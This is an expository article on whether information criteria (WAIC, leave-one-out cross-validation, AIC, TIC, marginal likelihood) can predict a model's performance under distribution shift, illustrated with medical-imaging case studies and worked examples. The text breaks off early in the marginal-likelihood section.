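# Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization Before Deployment with Information Criteria and Held-Out Estimates

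## What a developer wants to predict and what can be seen before deployment

Out-of-distribution generalization is how well a trained model performs on inputs from a different distribution than its training data. Developers want to predict it before they release a model. Several statistical scores are meant to predict performance on unseen data: cross-validation, the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), the marginal likelihood and its conditional version, and newer criteria for models with more parameters than training examples. Statisticians derived these scores mostly for new data from the training distribution. Whether they help with a different distribution depends on what the developer wants to predict and which data the developer can get before deployment.

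Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, trained a neural network to recognise tumour tissue in small patches of lymph-node slides, using 302,436 patches from three hospitals. The network was right on 96.8% of the training patches and 96.6% of another 33,560 held-out patches from the same hospitals. At two hospitals that had supplied no training data, its accuracy was 78.7% and 67.3%. The task comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, and has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so guessing would score 50%. Hospitals stain their slides differently, which is probably the main difference between their slides.

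The 96.6% is a sound estimate of accuracy at the three hospitals whose data produced it. The developer wants to know which measurement, made before the network was used at the other two hospitals, would have predicted the 79% and 67% accuracy there.

### Loss and predictive density

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct output. The source distribution $p_S(x,y)$ produces the training data and ordinary held-out data. The target distribution $p_T(x,y)$ produces what the model meets after deployment. A loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ puts a number on how bad the prediction $f(x)$ is when the right answer is $y$. The expected loss on the target is

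$$R_T(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_T}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

and $R_S(f)$ is the same average over the source. With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, accuracy is one minus the expected loss. In-distribution generalization concerns $R_S$ on examples outside the training set; out-of-distribution generalization concerns $R_T$. The difference matters even for simple estimates. As Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, point out, cross-validation that leaves out one example at a time is almost unbiased for the expected loss if $p_S=p_T$, and loses that property when the inputs shift.

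Most of the information criteria grade probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. Several come from Bayesian statistics, where the modeller starts with a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution over the model's parameters $\theta$ before any data arrive. Updating it on the training data $D$ gives the posterior $p(\theta\mid D)$, which is proportional to $p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$. Predictions then average over the posterior:

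$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

The log predictive density is the logarithm of the probability (or probability density, if the output is continuous) that this average gives to the output that occurs. Higher values are better, and the negative serves as a loss.

Two models can have the same accuracy but different log predictive densities. For example, two yes-or-no classifiers might each be right on 90 of 100 inputs. If one always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9, its average log predictive density, in natural logarithms, is −0.33. If the other always gives its chosen answer 0.999, its ten mistakes lower its average to −0.69, about the same as answering fifty-fifty every time. Benchmarks for distribution shift mostly report accuracy, so ranking models by log density can give a different order from the benchmark's even when the distribution hasn't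 shifted.

### How a target can differ from its source

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation $p(y\mid x)$ between input and correct output stays the same. For example, a new hospital's dye may make every slide slightly darker, but a pathologist would still give each slide the same diagnosis.

Under label shift, the frequency of each class, $p(y)$, changes, but its appearance, $p(x\mid y)$, does not. Kimura and Hino call this target shift. Disease rates, for example, differ greatly between hospitals. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports pneumonia in 34.2% of chest radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Suppose a detector catches 80% of pneumonias and wrongly flags 10% of the other images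 at both hospitals. About 81% of its flags would be correct at Mount Sinai, but only about 9% at the NIH. Its accuracy would still be higher at the NIH, at 90% compared with 87%, because nearly all the NIH images are negative. Whether the detector does better or worse at the NIH therefore depends on which metric the developer wants to predict.

The relation between input and output can also change, which many writers call concept shift. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts cholesterol from blood pressure, trained only on patients who complained of chest pain. At any given blood pressure, these patients have higher cholesterol than people in general, so the model overestimates cholesterol for everyone else.

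Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on pooled images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. (The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive image above a random negative one.) Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, so signs of which hospital an image came from helped predict pneumonia at the two training hospitals but not in Indiana. To test this explanation, they assembled training cohorts with the same overall pneumonia rate and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When one hospital's pneumonia rate was about ten times the other's, the network did better on new images from both hospitals and worse on images from Indiana than when the rates were equal.

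Federici and colleagues make the division exact. Let $t$ mark whether an example comes from the source or the target. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one variable reveals about another, and it splits into two parts:

$$I(x,y;t)=I(x;t)+I(y;t\mid x).$$

The left side is the whole distribution shift, and the right side splits it into covariate shift and concept shift. Label shift has no term of its own. It usually contributes to both terms, because changing $p(y)$ while $p(x\mid y)$ stays fixed generally changes both $p(x)$ and, by Bayes' rule, $p(y\mid x)$. Federici and colleagues also prove that the sum of a model's errors on source and target cannot fall below a multiple of the concept-shift term. So if the relation between $x$ and $y$ has changed, a model that fits the source perfectly must make errors on the target, however flexible it is. The source data do not define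 this relation for inputs with zero probability in the source, so predictions for those inputs require further assumptions.

A move to a new hospital usually changes the images, the frequency of disease and the labeling all at once. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on NIH radiographs and tested them at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Front-to-back views made up 38% of the NIH test images and 84% of the Stanford images with a recorded view. Edema, or fluid in the lungs, was present in 2% of the NIH images and 17% of the Stanford images. The NIH labels came from text mining of radiology reports and the Stanford labels from a consensus of radiologists, so the same image might well have received different labels under the two methods.

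### What to predict

The most ambitious goal is to predict the loss on the target itself, which a hospital could use to make a decision. A developer who only has to choose among candidate models can predict their ranking instead. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of performance predictors, allows for both. It describes judging an estimate of accuracy by its distance from the true value, and a surrogate score by whether it ranks models in the right order. A score can rank every candidate correctly without showing whether the best one has 95% or 60% accuracy.

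Much of the literature predicts neither of these, but the drop from source to target. Two made-up models show the trouble with that.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 99% | 75% |
| Held-out source accuracy | 95% | 74% |
| Target accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Training minus target | 19 points | 5 points |
| Held-out source minus target | 15 points | 4 points |

Model B has by far the smaller drop, but it is ten points less accurate at the new hospital. A program that answers "tumour" to every patch has no drop at all, because it scores 50% on any balanced data. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) use measures that should predict the shifted gap, which is the difference between training accuracy and accuracy on shifted images. They warn that minimizing this gap can favour a model with lower accuracy on both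 source and target.

The drop is also hard to interpret, even after it has been measured. *WILDS* discusses a wheat-head detector that moves from European fields to North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the new fields, the heads are harder to pick out and even a model trained there would score lower, so part of the drop reflects a harder task. Similarly, *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) uses data from several hospitals and attributes much of the gap between internal and external validation to differences in distribution rather than failure of the model. The cause of the gap matters to a developer looking for something to repair, but patients at the new hospital are affected by the model's accuracy there whatever the cause.

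Developers sometimes worry about a specific bad behaviour, which even a perfect forecast of average performance can miss. For one classifier tested by Chapagai and colleagues, the average AUC on the eight findings that the NIH and Stanford labels share fell only from 0.857 on NIH data to 0.824 on Stanford data. Yet the share of edema cases it flagged fell from 42.4% to 0.8% (one radiograph out of 121). The classifier still ranked edema images above the others reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.83, but the cut-off tuned on NIH data was far too high for the Stanford images.

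### What the developer has to go on

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, sort evaluation methods by the test data they require: labelled, unlabelled or none. Before release, labelled data from the target are scarce, so developers often have to use labelled data from another shift instead. That leaves three situations, in which the developer has labelled data from another shift, unlabelled data from the target, or no test data.

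A developer who has only source data can use the training set, held-out examples from the same distribution, and the model. These are enough to compute the information criteria and measures of how steeply the training loss rises around the fitted parameters. Nakai and colleagues work under this restriction, computing every measure from the original training photographs before they evaluate a model on corrupted versions. A source-only measure may still rank models usefully, but because it has the same value for every target, it could not have been the right forecast for both 78.7% and 67.3%.

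Developers who have labelled data from other shifts can use them to test a model before deployment. *WILDS* reserves one new hospital for choosing the model's settings and a different one for the final test. In the tumour case, the score of 78.7% at the first hospital would have been a useful warning about the second, though the score there was eleven points lower. Developers can also simulate a shift by altering labelled images. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) did this for mammography by simulating a change of scanner. The simulation predicted the direction of the real change in performance in 96% of the combinations of model and scanner, and the correlation between simulated and real changes was 0.69. But it underestimated the size of the real changes, so it was better at predicting whether a model would get worse than by how much.

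A developer can often obtain unlabelled target inputs, since a hospital can export images long before a pathologist has time to label them. The developer can then check, for instance, how confident the model is on these images. Unlabelled inputs contain information about $p_T(x)$, and so about covariate shift, but none about a change in $p(y\mid x)$ without further assumptions, because that term involves the labels. Nakai and colleagues note that a method based on unlabelled target inputs uses different information from their source-only measures and estimates a different quantity, and they do not attempt a matched comparison.

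A modest labelled sample from the target would make most of this unnecessary. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) tested this on the tumour task by measuring the accuracy of many models on 1% of the images from the new hospital, fewer than a thousand. This accuracy had a correlation of 99.87% with accuracy on the target test set, while accuracy at the training hospitals did not correlate with it. The high correlation is expected, because the sample was drawn at random from the same images. The result is weaker evidence about the hospital's future patients, because all the test images come from ten slides (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021).

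### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Predicting a model's performance is a different task from detecting that a single input is unusual. A detector of unusual inputs compares one image at a time with the training data, and the model may still classify a flagged image correctly. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital system a radiograph came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. A detector of foreign images could therefore have flagged almost every radiograph that crossed between the two, whether or not a pneumonia model performed worse on them. The pneumonia models in the study kept much of their performance. The AUC of the model trained at the NIH fell from 0.750 on NIH images to 0.695 on Mount Sinai images, and that of the model trained at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 on Mount Sinai images to 0.717 on NIH images.

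Flagging predictions that are likely to be wrong is closer to what a developer needs, but it too works case by case. Chapagai and colleagues used the distance between a classifier's score and its cut-off as a sign of confidence. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one classifier's positive findings were false, and keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%. Confidence therefore helps a radiologist decide which findings to check first. The 56.6% figure came from labels that five radiologists had agreed on.

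## Cross-validation and WAIC

A developer who has only source data can hold out some labelled examples, train on the rest and measure the loss on the held-out part. When examples are scarce this is wasteful, because the model learns from less data and the small held-out set gives a noisy estimate. Cross-validation uses every example for both purposes, in different fits of the model:

1. Shuffle the $n$ examples and divide them into $K$ groups of about equal size, often ten.
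2. Hold out one group and fit the model to the others.
3. Score the fitted model's predictions on the held-out group, by log predictive density or another loss.
4. Do the same for each remaining group and average the $n$ scores.

Each fit uses slightly less data than the final model, so the estimate is a little pessimistic. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, note that with ten or more groups this bias is typically small compared with the estimate's random variation. Some of that variation comes from the shuffle. Repeating the procedure with new shuffles reduces it, but each repetition requires $K$ more fits.

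The choice of groups determines what cross-validation estimates. If one patient supplies twenty images and shuffling spreads them across the groups, the score estimates performance on new images of patients already in the training data. Vehtari and colleagues suggest treating all of a patient's observations as one unit when the aim is to predict for new patients. Developers can also hold out whole hospitals, which tests the model on labelled data from another distribution shift.

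Leave-one-out cross-validation takes $K=n$. Write $D_{-i}$ for the training data without example $i$. The leave-one-out loss is

$$\text{LOO}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p(y_i\mid x_i,D_{-i}).$$

Leave-one-out cross-validation removes nearly all of the pessimistic bias, since each fit omits only one example, but it requires $n$ fits. For the tumour network, that would mean 302,436 training runs.

### Leave-one-out from one set of posterior draws

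Bayesian modellers can avoid the refitting. The posterior is proportional to the prior times one factor for each training example, so leaving out example $i$ just removes a factor:

$$p(\theta\mid D_{-i})\;\propto\;\frac{p(\theta\mid D)}{p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)}.$$

Suppose the modeller has $S$ draws $\theta^1,\dots,\theta^S$ from the full posterior. Giving each draw the weight $1/p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta^s)$ makes the sample stand in for draws from the posterior without example $i$. This is a form of importance sampling, a general method for correcting draws from the wrong distribution. The weighted average of the probabilities for $y_i$ then simplifies to their harmonic mean:

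$$p(y_i\mid x_i,D_{-i})\approx\left[\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S\frac{1}{p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta^s)}\right]^{-1}.$$

However, a harmonic mean depends heavily on its smallest entries. If four draws give the correct answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01, the harmonic mean is about 0.04. Without the last draw, it would be 0.8. Even thousands of draws may not fix this, because the weights can have infinite variance.

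Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS) tames the largest weights. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, give the current version, which runs as follows for each training example:

1. Compute the $S$ weights and sort them.
2. Take the $M$ largest, where $M$ is the smaller of $S/5$ and $3\sqrt S$, rounded down. For 4,000 draws, $M$ is 189.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for long tails, to these $M$ weights. Its shape parameter $k$ measures how heavy the tail is, and $\hat k$ is the estimate.
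4. Replace the $M$ weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, capped at the largest original weight.
5. Average the probabilities for $y_i$ using the smoothed weights.

Summing the logarithms of these averages over the training examples gives the approximation known as PSIS-LOO. The smoothing introduces some bias but makes the variance finite.

The same fit also gives an estimate $\hat k$ that serves as a diagnostic. The original weights have finite variance if $k$ is below 0.5, a finite mean but infinite variance if it is between 0.5 and 1, and no finite mean if it is above 1. The smoothed estimate still works well in practice for $k$ somewhat above 0.5, so the 2024 version issues a warning only when $\hat k$ exceeds the smaller of $1-1/\log_{10}S$ and 0.7. The threshold is therefore 0.5 for $S=100$ draws and 0.7 for more than about 2,200 draws.

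Because every example has its own $\hat k$, the modeller can see which ones cause the problem. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry tried this on 21 days of measurements from a plant that oxidises ammonia. Earlier theoretical work had proved that the weights for one of those days have infinite variance, and the $\hat k$ for that day was high, close to 1. When they replaced the model's normal errors with a Student-t distribution, which allows for outliers, both $\hat k$ and the approximation error fell. Other remedies are to draw directly from the posterior that leaves out the problem example or, if there are many, to go back to $K$-fold cross-validation.

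A high $\hat k$ means that removing one training example changes the posterior a lot. The *loo glossary* for the Bayesian modelling program Stan adds that very high values often point to outliers, a misspecified model or mistakes in data processing. These problems all concern the source data. The weights compare two posteriors over parameters, both fitted to source examples, so a low $\hat k$ for every example supports the leave-one-out calculation but is not evidence that the target resembles the source.

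### Why training loss is optimistic

Information criteria add a correction to the training loss because training loss tends to understate the loss on new data, even in very simple cases. Suppose the data come from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the model has a single parameter, the mean, which the modeller sets to the average of $n$ training examples. This average minimizes the squared distance to those examples, so it fits them at least as well as the true mean does. Averaged over datasets, its training loss is $1/(2n)$ lower than the true mean's, and its loss on new examples is $1/(2n)$ higher because of sampling error. Training loss therefore understates the loss on new source data by $1/n$ on average, even though the model has the correct form.

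Under standard conditions each additional parameter adds about another $1/n$. This is the reasoning behind the Akaike information criterion (AIC) of 1973. For a model with $k$ parameters and maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$, the criterion per example is

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\hat\theta)+\frac kn.$$

(Akaike's own scale is $2n$ times this.) Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, point out that the count $k$ is too large when a prior or a hierarchical structure constrains the parameters, because constrained parameters fit noise less freely. They also stress that such corrections are at best right on average over datasets, and may be off for the dataset at hand.

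The parameter count can also be too small a correction. If the model above is fitted to data with variance 4, the gap between training loss and expected loss on new data is $4/n$, because the mean is fitted to noise with four times the variance, but AIC still adds only $1/n$.

Takeuchi's information criterion (TIC), from 1976, handles misspecified models of this kind. As *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (2019) presents it, the estimated gap is

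$$\frac1n\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(H^{-1}C\big).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the expected loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves around the fitted parameters. $C$ is the covariance of the loss gradients across examples, which measures how much examples pull the parameters in different directions. If the model is correct, the two matrices are equal at the best parameters and the trace is $k$, as in AIC. In the example with variance 4, $H=1$ and $C=4$, so TIC gives the right gap of $4/n$.

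Both matrices are averages over the distribution that produced the training data, and in practice the modeller has to estimate them from a sample. In deep networks, most eigenvalues of $H$ are also close to zero, so inverting the matrix means dividing by numbers near zero. The 2019 paper deals with this by discarding every eigenvalue smaller than a set fraction of the largest. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) finds that TIC expresses the generalization gap well for deep networks close to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters during training. An earlier test had covered only two-layer networks with at most a few hundred parameters. The gap here is between performance on a training sample and performance on the distribution it came from.

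### WAIC

WAIC replaces the parameter count with a quantity calculated from the posterior. In the per-example form,

$$\text{WAIC}=T+\frac Vn,$$

$$T=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p(y_i\mid x_i,D),\qquad V=\sum_{i=1}^n\operatorname{Var}_{\theta\mid D}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\big].$$

$T$ is the training loss of the Bayesian prediction, which averages over the posterior. To compute $T$ and $V$, the modeller fills a table with one row per training example and one column per posterior draw, where each cell holds the probability that the draw gives to the correct output. Each row contributes the logarithm of its average to $T$ and the variance of its cells' logarithms to $V$. Gelman and colleagues multiply the total by $2n$ to match Akaike's scale, so published WAIC values for the same model and data can differ by that factor.

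$V$ is an effective number of parameters. A parameter that the data determine freely contributes about 1, and one that the prior fixes completely contributes 0. For a normal mean whose prior carries as much information as the data, $V$ is about one half. In regular models, roughly those where each parameter setting gives different predictions and the loss curves upward in every direction, $V$ approaches the trace in Takeuchi's criterion as $n$ grows. In the example with variance 4, $V$ is close to 4, and computing it doesn't require inverting a Hessian.

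Gelman and colleagues compare the criteria on a regression that predicts the incumbent party's vote share in 15 US presidential elections from income growth. The model's three parameters are an intercept, a slope and an error variance. The training loss $T$ is 2.73 per election. With $V=2.7$, WAIC is 2.91, and exact leave-one-out cross-validation, which took 15 fits, gives 2.92.

They also point out that, when a model has inputs, leave-one-out predicts the output at an input whose label is missing from the training data, while WAIC concerns new outputs at inputs the model has already been fitted to. Leave-one-out is the harder test for a very flexible model, where the prediction at one input hardly depends on the data elsewhere. Neither involves inputs from a different distribution, and Gelman and colleagues expressly consider only future inputs that match the observed ones or follow the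 same distribution. Statisticians have weighted versions of these estimates for covariate shift, but the weights require information about the target inputs.

### Watanabe's equivalence theorem

AIC and TIC assume that the loss has a single best parameter setting and is bowl-shaped around it. Neural networks violate this assumption because swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, leaves every prediction unchanged, and if a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights have no effect. Such models are called singular, and classical formulas that assume a bowl-shaped loss do not apply to them.

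Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, proved that WAIC nevertheless agrees with Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation:

$$\text{LOO}=\text{WAIC}+O_p\!\left(\frac1{n^2}\right).$$

The last term is a random difference that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^2$, so the two scores agree on each dataset up to that difference, not only on average.

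The core of the argument is a Taylor expansion. Define

$$F(\alpha)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\mathbb E_{\theta\mid D}\big[p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)^{\alpha}\big].$$

By the harmonic-mean formula, the leave-one-out loss is $F(-1)$. The training loss $T$ is $-F(1)$, and $V/n$ is the second derivative $F''(0)$, so WAIC is $-F(1)+F''(0)$. Expanding both around zero gives the same first three terms:

$$-F'(0)+\tfrac12F''(0)-\tfrac16F'''(0).$$

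Cross-validation and WAIC first differ in the fourth-order term of their expansions, by $F^{(4)}(0)/12$. The hard part of the proof is showing that this derivative still shrinks like $1/n^2$ in singular models. To show this, Watanabe uses algebraic geometry to put the log-likelihood into a standard form.

The theorem requires the parameters to lie in a closed and bounded set and the log-likelihood to be an analytic function of them, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point. Networks built from the smooth function tanh can meet the analyticity condition, but ReLU networks don't meet it as stated because ReLU has a kink at zero. All the best parameter settings must also give the same predictions, and near them the average excess loss must be at least a constant multiple of the average squared difference in log-likelihood. This last condition holds if the model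 is regular or can represent the true distribution exactly. It sometimes fails for singular models that can't represent the distribution exactly, which usually include neural networks trained on real images, and the errors may then behave differently.

For deployment, the most important assumption is that the training examples and the future example are independent draws from the same distribution. WAIC and leave-one-out are both computed from the training data, so they still agree with each other if only the deployment distribution changes, but neither then reliably estimates the loss on future data. Finding that they agree is therefore a check on the approximation and gives a developer no information about the shift.

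Watanabe tested the theorem on a neural network with three hidden units and 18 parameters, trained on data from a network with one hidden unit, so that many parameter settings were equally good. Over 100 training sets of 200 examples each, the Bayesian prediction's loss on new data exceeded the best possible loss by 0.0264 on average. The estimate of this excess was 0.0278 with WAIC and 0.0298 with leave-one-out cross-validation approximated by importance sampling. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.996.

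An older Bayesian criterion, the deviance information criterion (DIC), failed badly on the same task, estimating the excess at −35.1. Its standard form evaluates the model at the average of the posterior draws, and in a singular model the average of several good parameter settings can be a bad setting.

### A worked example, before and after a shift

Take 100 draws from a normal distribution with known variance 1 and unknown mean, and give the mean a flat prior. The posterior for the mean is then normal, centred on the sample average $\bar y$ with variance $1/100$. The predictive distribution for a new value is normal with the same centre and variance 1.01, the extra 0.01 being the uncertainty about the mean. Assume that the sample variance happens to equal its expected value of 1. Gelman and colleagues derive exact formulas for this model, which give

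$$T=\tfrac12\log(2\pi)+\tfrac12\log(1.01)+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{0.99}{1.01}\approx1.414,$$

$$V=\frac{99}{100}+\frac1{200}=0.995.$$

WAIC is therefore $1.414+0.00995\approx1.424$ nats. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms.) Exact leave-one-out cross-validation gives the same value to within about a millionth of a nat. The expected loss on new source data, averaged over training sets, is also 1.424, so WAIC is accurate within the source.

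Now let the deployment mean move by one standard deviation. The average squared distance between a new value and $\bar y$ rises from 1.01 to 2.01, and the expected loss becomes

$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi)+\tfrac12\log(1.01)+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{2.01}{1.01}\approx1.919.$$

WAIC is still 1.424, because none of the numbers in its formula has changed. The shift raises the loss by about 0.50 nats, roughly fifty times the correction $V/n$. Collecting more source data doesn't help. With 10,000 draws the correction shrinks to 0.0001, but the shift still adds about 0.50 nats.

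The usual error bar doesn't account for the shift either. Modellers estimate the standard error of WAIC or leave-one-out from the spread of the $n$ individual losses, which here gives about 0.07 nats. The loss after the shift is seven standard errors from the estimate. The standard error measures only the uncertainty from having a finite sample of the source. Even for that, according to the *loo glossary*, the actual error can be twice as large when $n$ is small or the model is badly misspecified.

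The example also illustrates a second theorem in Watanabe's paper, which concerns individual datasets. Suppose $\bar y$ misses the true mean by $\delta$. The model's loss on new source data then exceeds the best possible by about $\delta^2/2$. But the sample average fits the training data better than the true mean does by the same $\delta^2/2$, so leave-one-out estimates the excess as about $1/n-\delta^2/2$. The real and estimated excesses therefore always add up to about $1/n$. If $n=100$ and $\delta=0.2$, the real excess is 0.02 and the estimate is −0.01.

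Watanabe proves the general version, in which the sum is approximately $2\lambda/n$. Here $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, a measure of effective complexity that equals half the parameter count in regular models. In the small network experiment, the correlation of the real excess was −0.854 with the leave-one-out estimate and −0.873 with WAIC. Choosing a model or a prior by either score lowers the loss on average, but an unusually good score on one dataset can accompany an unusually poor fit.

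### Neural networks and approximate posteriors

WAIC can be inaccurate even without distribution shift when a model has few observations per parameter. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry show this with a classic dataset on eight New Jersey high schools, each of which ran its own experiment on a test-preparation programme. The model has one effect per school and assumes that these effects come from a common population. Each effect has only one observation, so if a school is left out, its effect has to be inferred from the other seven.

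Vehtari and colleagues multiplied the observed school effects by factors from 0.1 to 4 and kept the standard errors fixed. Up to a factor of about 1.5, WAIC, PSIS-LOO and exact leave-one-out largely agreed. With larger factors, the schools became less alike, so leaving one out changed the posterior more, and eventually all the approximations failed. WAIC began to fail when the posterior variance of a single school's log-likelihood exceeded 0.4. This threshold is a rule of thumb from simulations, since WAIC has no theory like that behind PSIS-LOO's $\hat k$ diagnostic. PSIS-LOO was the most robust approximation, and Stan's *Package 'loo'* recommends it over WAIC because of its diagnostics.

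The *loo glossary* notes that predicting a left-out observation may be difficult, even for the true model, when there is more than one parameter for every five observations. Modern neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, and their posterior is hard to obtain. For his 18-parameter model, Watanabe ran ten long random walks through parameter space for each training set and kept 2,000 draws. He warns that if the draws represent the posterior poorly, WAIC, exact leave-one-out and its importance-sampling approximation may all differ. For networks with millions of parameters, developers use substitutes that need less computation, such as a handful of separately trained networks or a variational posterior, which is a simple distribution fitted to resemble the real one.

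This mostly makes $V$ inaccurate. A single trained network has no spread, so $V$ is zero and WAIC reduces to the training loss it was supposed to correct. An approximation narrower than the true posterior will usually make $V$ too small as well. Five networks give some spread, but a variance estimated from five normally distributed values has a standard error of about 70% of the variance itself. Summing over many training examples averages out only part of this error, because every term uses the same five networks.

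The problem is worse for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. Suppose five networks for a two-class task each give every training label a probability of at least 0.999. Then $T$ is at most 0.001, and $V/n$ is less than a millionth because all the log-probabilities are close to zero, so WAIC is about 0.001 or less. Now suppose the averaged prediction is wrong on 10% of new source examples. In each of these, the correct class has a probability below one half and the loss is at least 0.69 nats, so the true average loss is at least 0.069. WAIC is therefore too low by a factor of about 70 or more, even without any shift. $V$ is small because the networks agree on the training labels, but they may not agree on new inputs.

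Modellers can partly check an approximate posterior with the diagnostic $\hat k$. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* recommends it whenever draws from one distribution are used in place of draws from another, and *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) uses it to evaluate variational posteriors. A high value shows that the approximation is too far from the true posterior for reweighting to correct it. In high dimensions the importance weights can vary by orders of magnitude, so a few draws dominate the result, and a large network's approximate posterior is unlikely to pass the check.

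$T$ and $V$ describe the prediction averaged over the posterior, so even with a perfect posterior they would not match a single deployed network. An ordinary held-out set avoids all of these difficulties when labelled source data are plentiful. If the tumour network's 33,560 held-out patches were independent, the standard error of its 96.6% accuracy would be about 0.1 percentage points, and WAIC could add little to that estimate.

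### A score for single inputs

WAIC has also been used for a different purpose, detecting unusual inputs. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) studies generative models, which assign a probability density to an image instead of predicting its label. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images, although one might expect it to give low density to images unlike its training data.

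Part of the explanation may be that density is a poor guide to what is typical in high dimensions. In a normal distribution with 784 independent dimensions of variance 1, the density is highest at the centre, yet nearly all draws lie about 28 units away from it. Errors in the fitted density are another possible cause. To guard against those, Choi and colleagues trained five models from different random starting points and scored each image $x$ by

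$$\mathbb E_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]-\operatorname{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)],$$

treating the five models as draws from a posterior. A low score marks an image as unusual. The score separated the house numbers from CIFAR-10 and outperformed the baseline methods on most of their tests. This surprised them, because in a toy example with normal data it had the same weakness as plain density, being highest at the centre. They found that the five models disagreed more about the house numbers, which the variance term penalises.

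The formula resembles WAIC with the sign reversed, but the variance serves a different purpose. In WAIC, the variance corrects for scoring the model on the same examples it was fitted to, and the result estimates average loss on future data. The log density of a new image needs no such correction because the image wasn't used in fitting. Here the variance measures disagreement among the models, and the equivalence theorem doesn't apply. The score also requires the deployment input itself, whereas WAIC needs only training data. Like other detectors of unusual inputs, the score doesn't estimate how often a classifier is wrong.

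## Marginal likelihood and its conditional version

WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation score a model that has already learned from nearly all the training data. The marginal likelihood, or evidence, scores a model that starts from its prior alone. It is the probability that the model gives to the training outputs, averaged over the prior:

$$p(D)=\int p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

In principle, a modeller could estimate the marginal likelihood by drawing parameter settings at random from the prior, computing the probability of the whole training set under each one, and averaging. Higher values are better, and modellers usually work with the logarithm. If two models were equally plausible beforehand, the ratio of their marginal likelihoods (the Bayes factor) equals the odds between them given the data.

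The chain rule of probability turns the same number into a series of predictions. With $D_{<i}$ for the examples that come before example $i$,

$$\log p(D)=\sum_{i=1}^n\log p(y_i\mid x_i,D_{<i}).$$

The model predicts the first output from its prior, updates on it, predicts the second, and so on. It never predicts an output it has already updated on, so the marginal likelihood doesn't need the correction for optimism that AIC and WAIC add to the training loss.

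### The Occam factor

A model's probabilities over all possible datasets must sum to one, so a model that can produce many different datasets cannot give each of them a high probability. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, compare a straight line through the origin with a polynomial of degree 100, using a standard normal prior for every coefficient. Both models can fit data that lie on a line, but the straight-line model has the higher marginal likelihood because the polynomial spreads its probability over a huge range of curves. The paper also uses the irregularities in Mercury's orbit as a historical example. General relativity was compatible with few orbits other than the observed one, so it has a much higher marginal likelihood than explanations such as an undiscovered planet, which could have accounted for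 many different orbits.

For a single parameter whose posterior has one peak, at $\hat\theta$, the integral is roughly a height times a width:

$$p(D)\approx p(D\mid\hat\theta)\times\frac{\sigma_{\text{posterior}}}{\sigma_{\text{prior}}}.$$

The first factor measures how well the best parameter setting fits the data. The second is the Occam factor, the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. If the data narrow a parameter from a width of 10 to a width of 0.1, the Occam factor is 1/100, which lowers the log evidence by 4.6. A parameter that the data don't constrain doesn't lower the evidence, because its posterior is as wide as its prior.

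An exact version holds for any number of parameters:

$$\log p(D)=\mathbb E_{\theta\mid D}\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta\mid D)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

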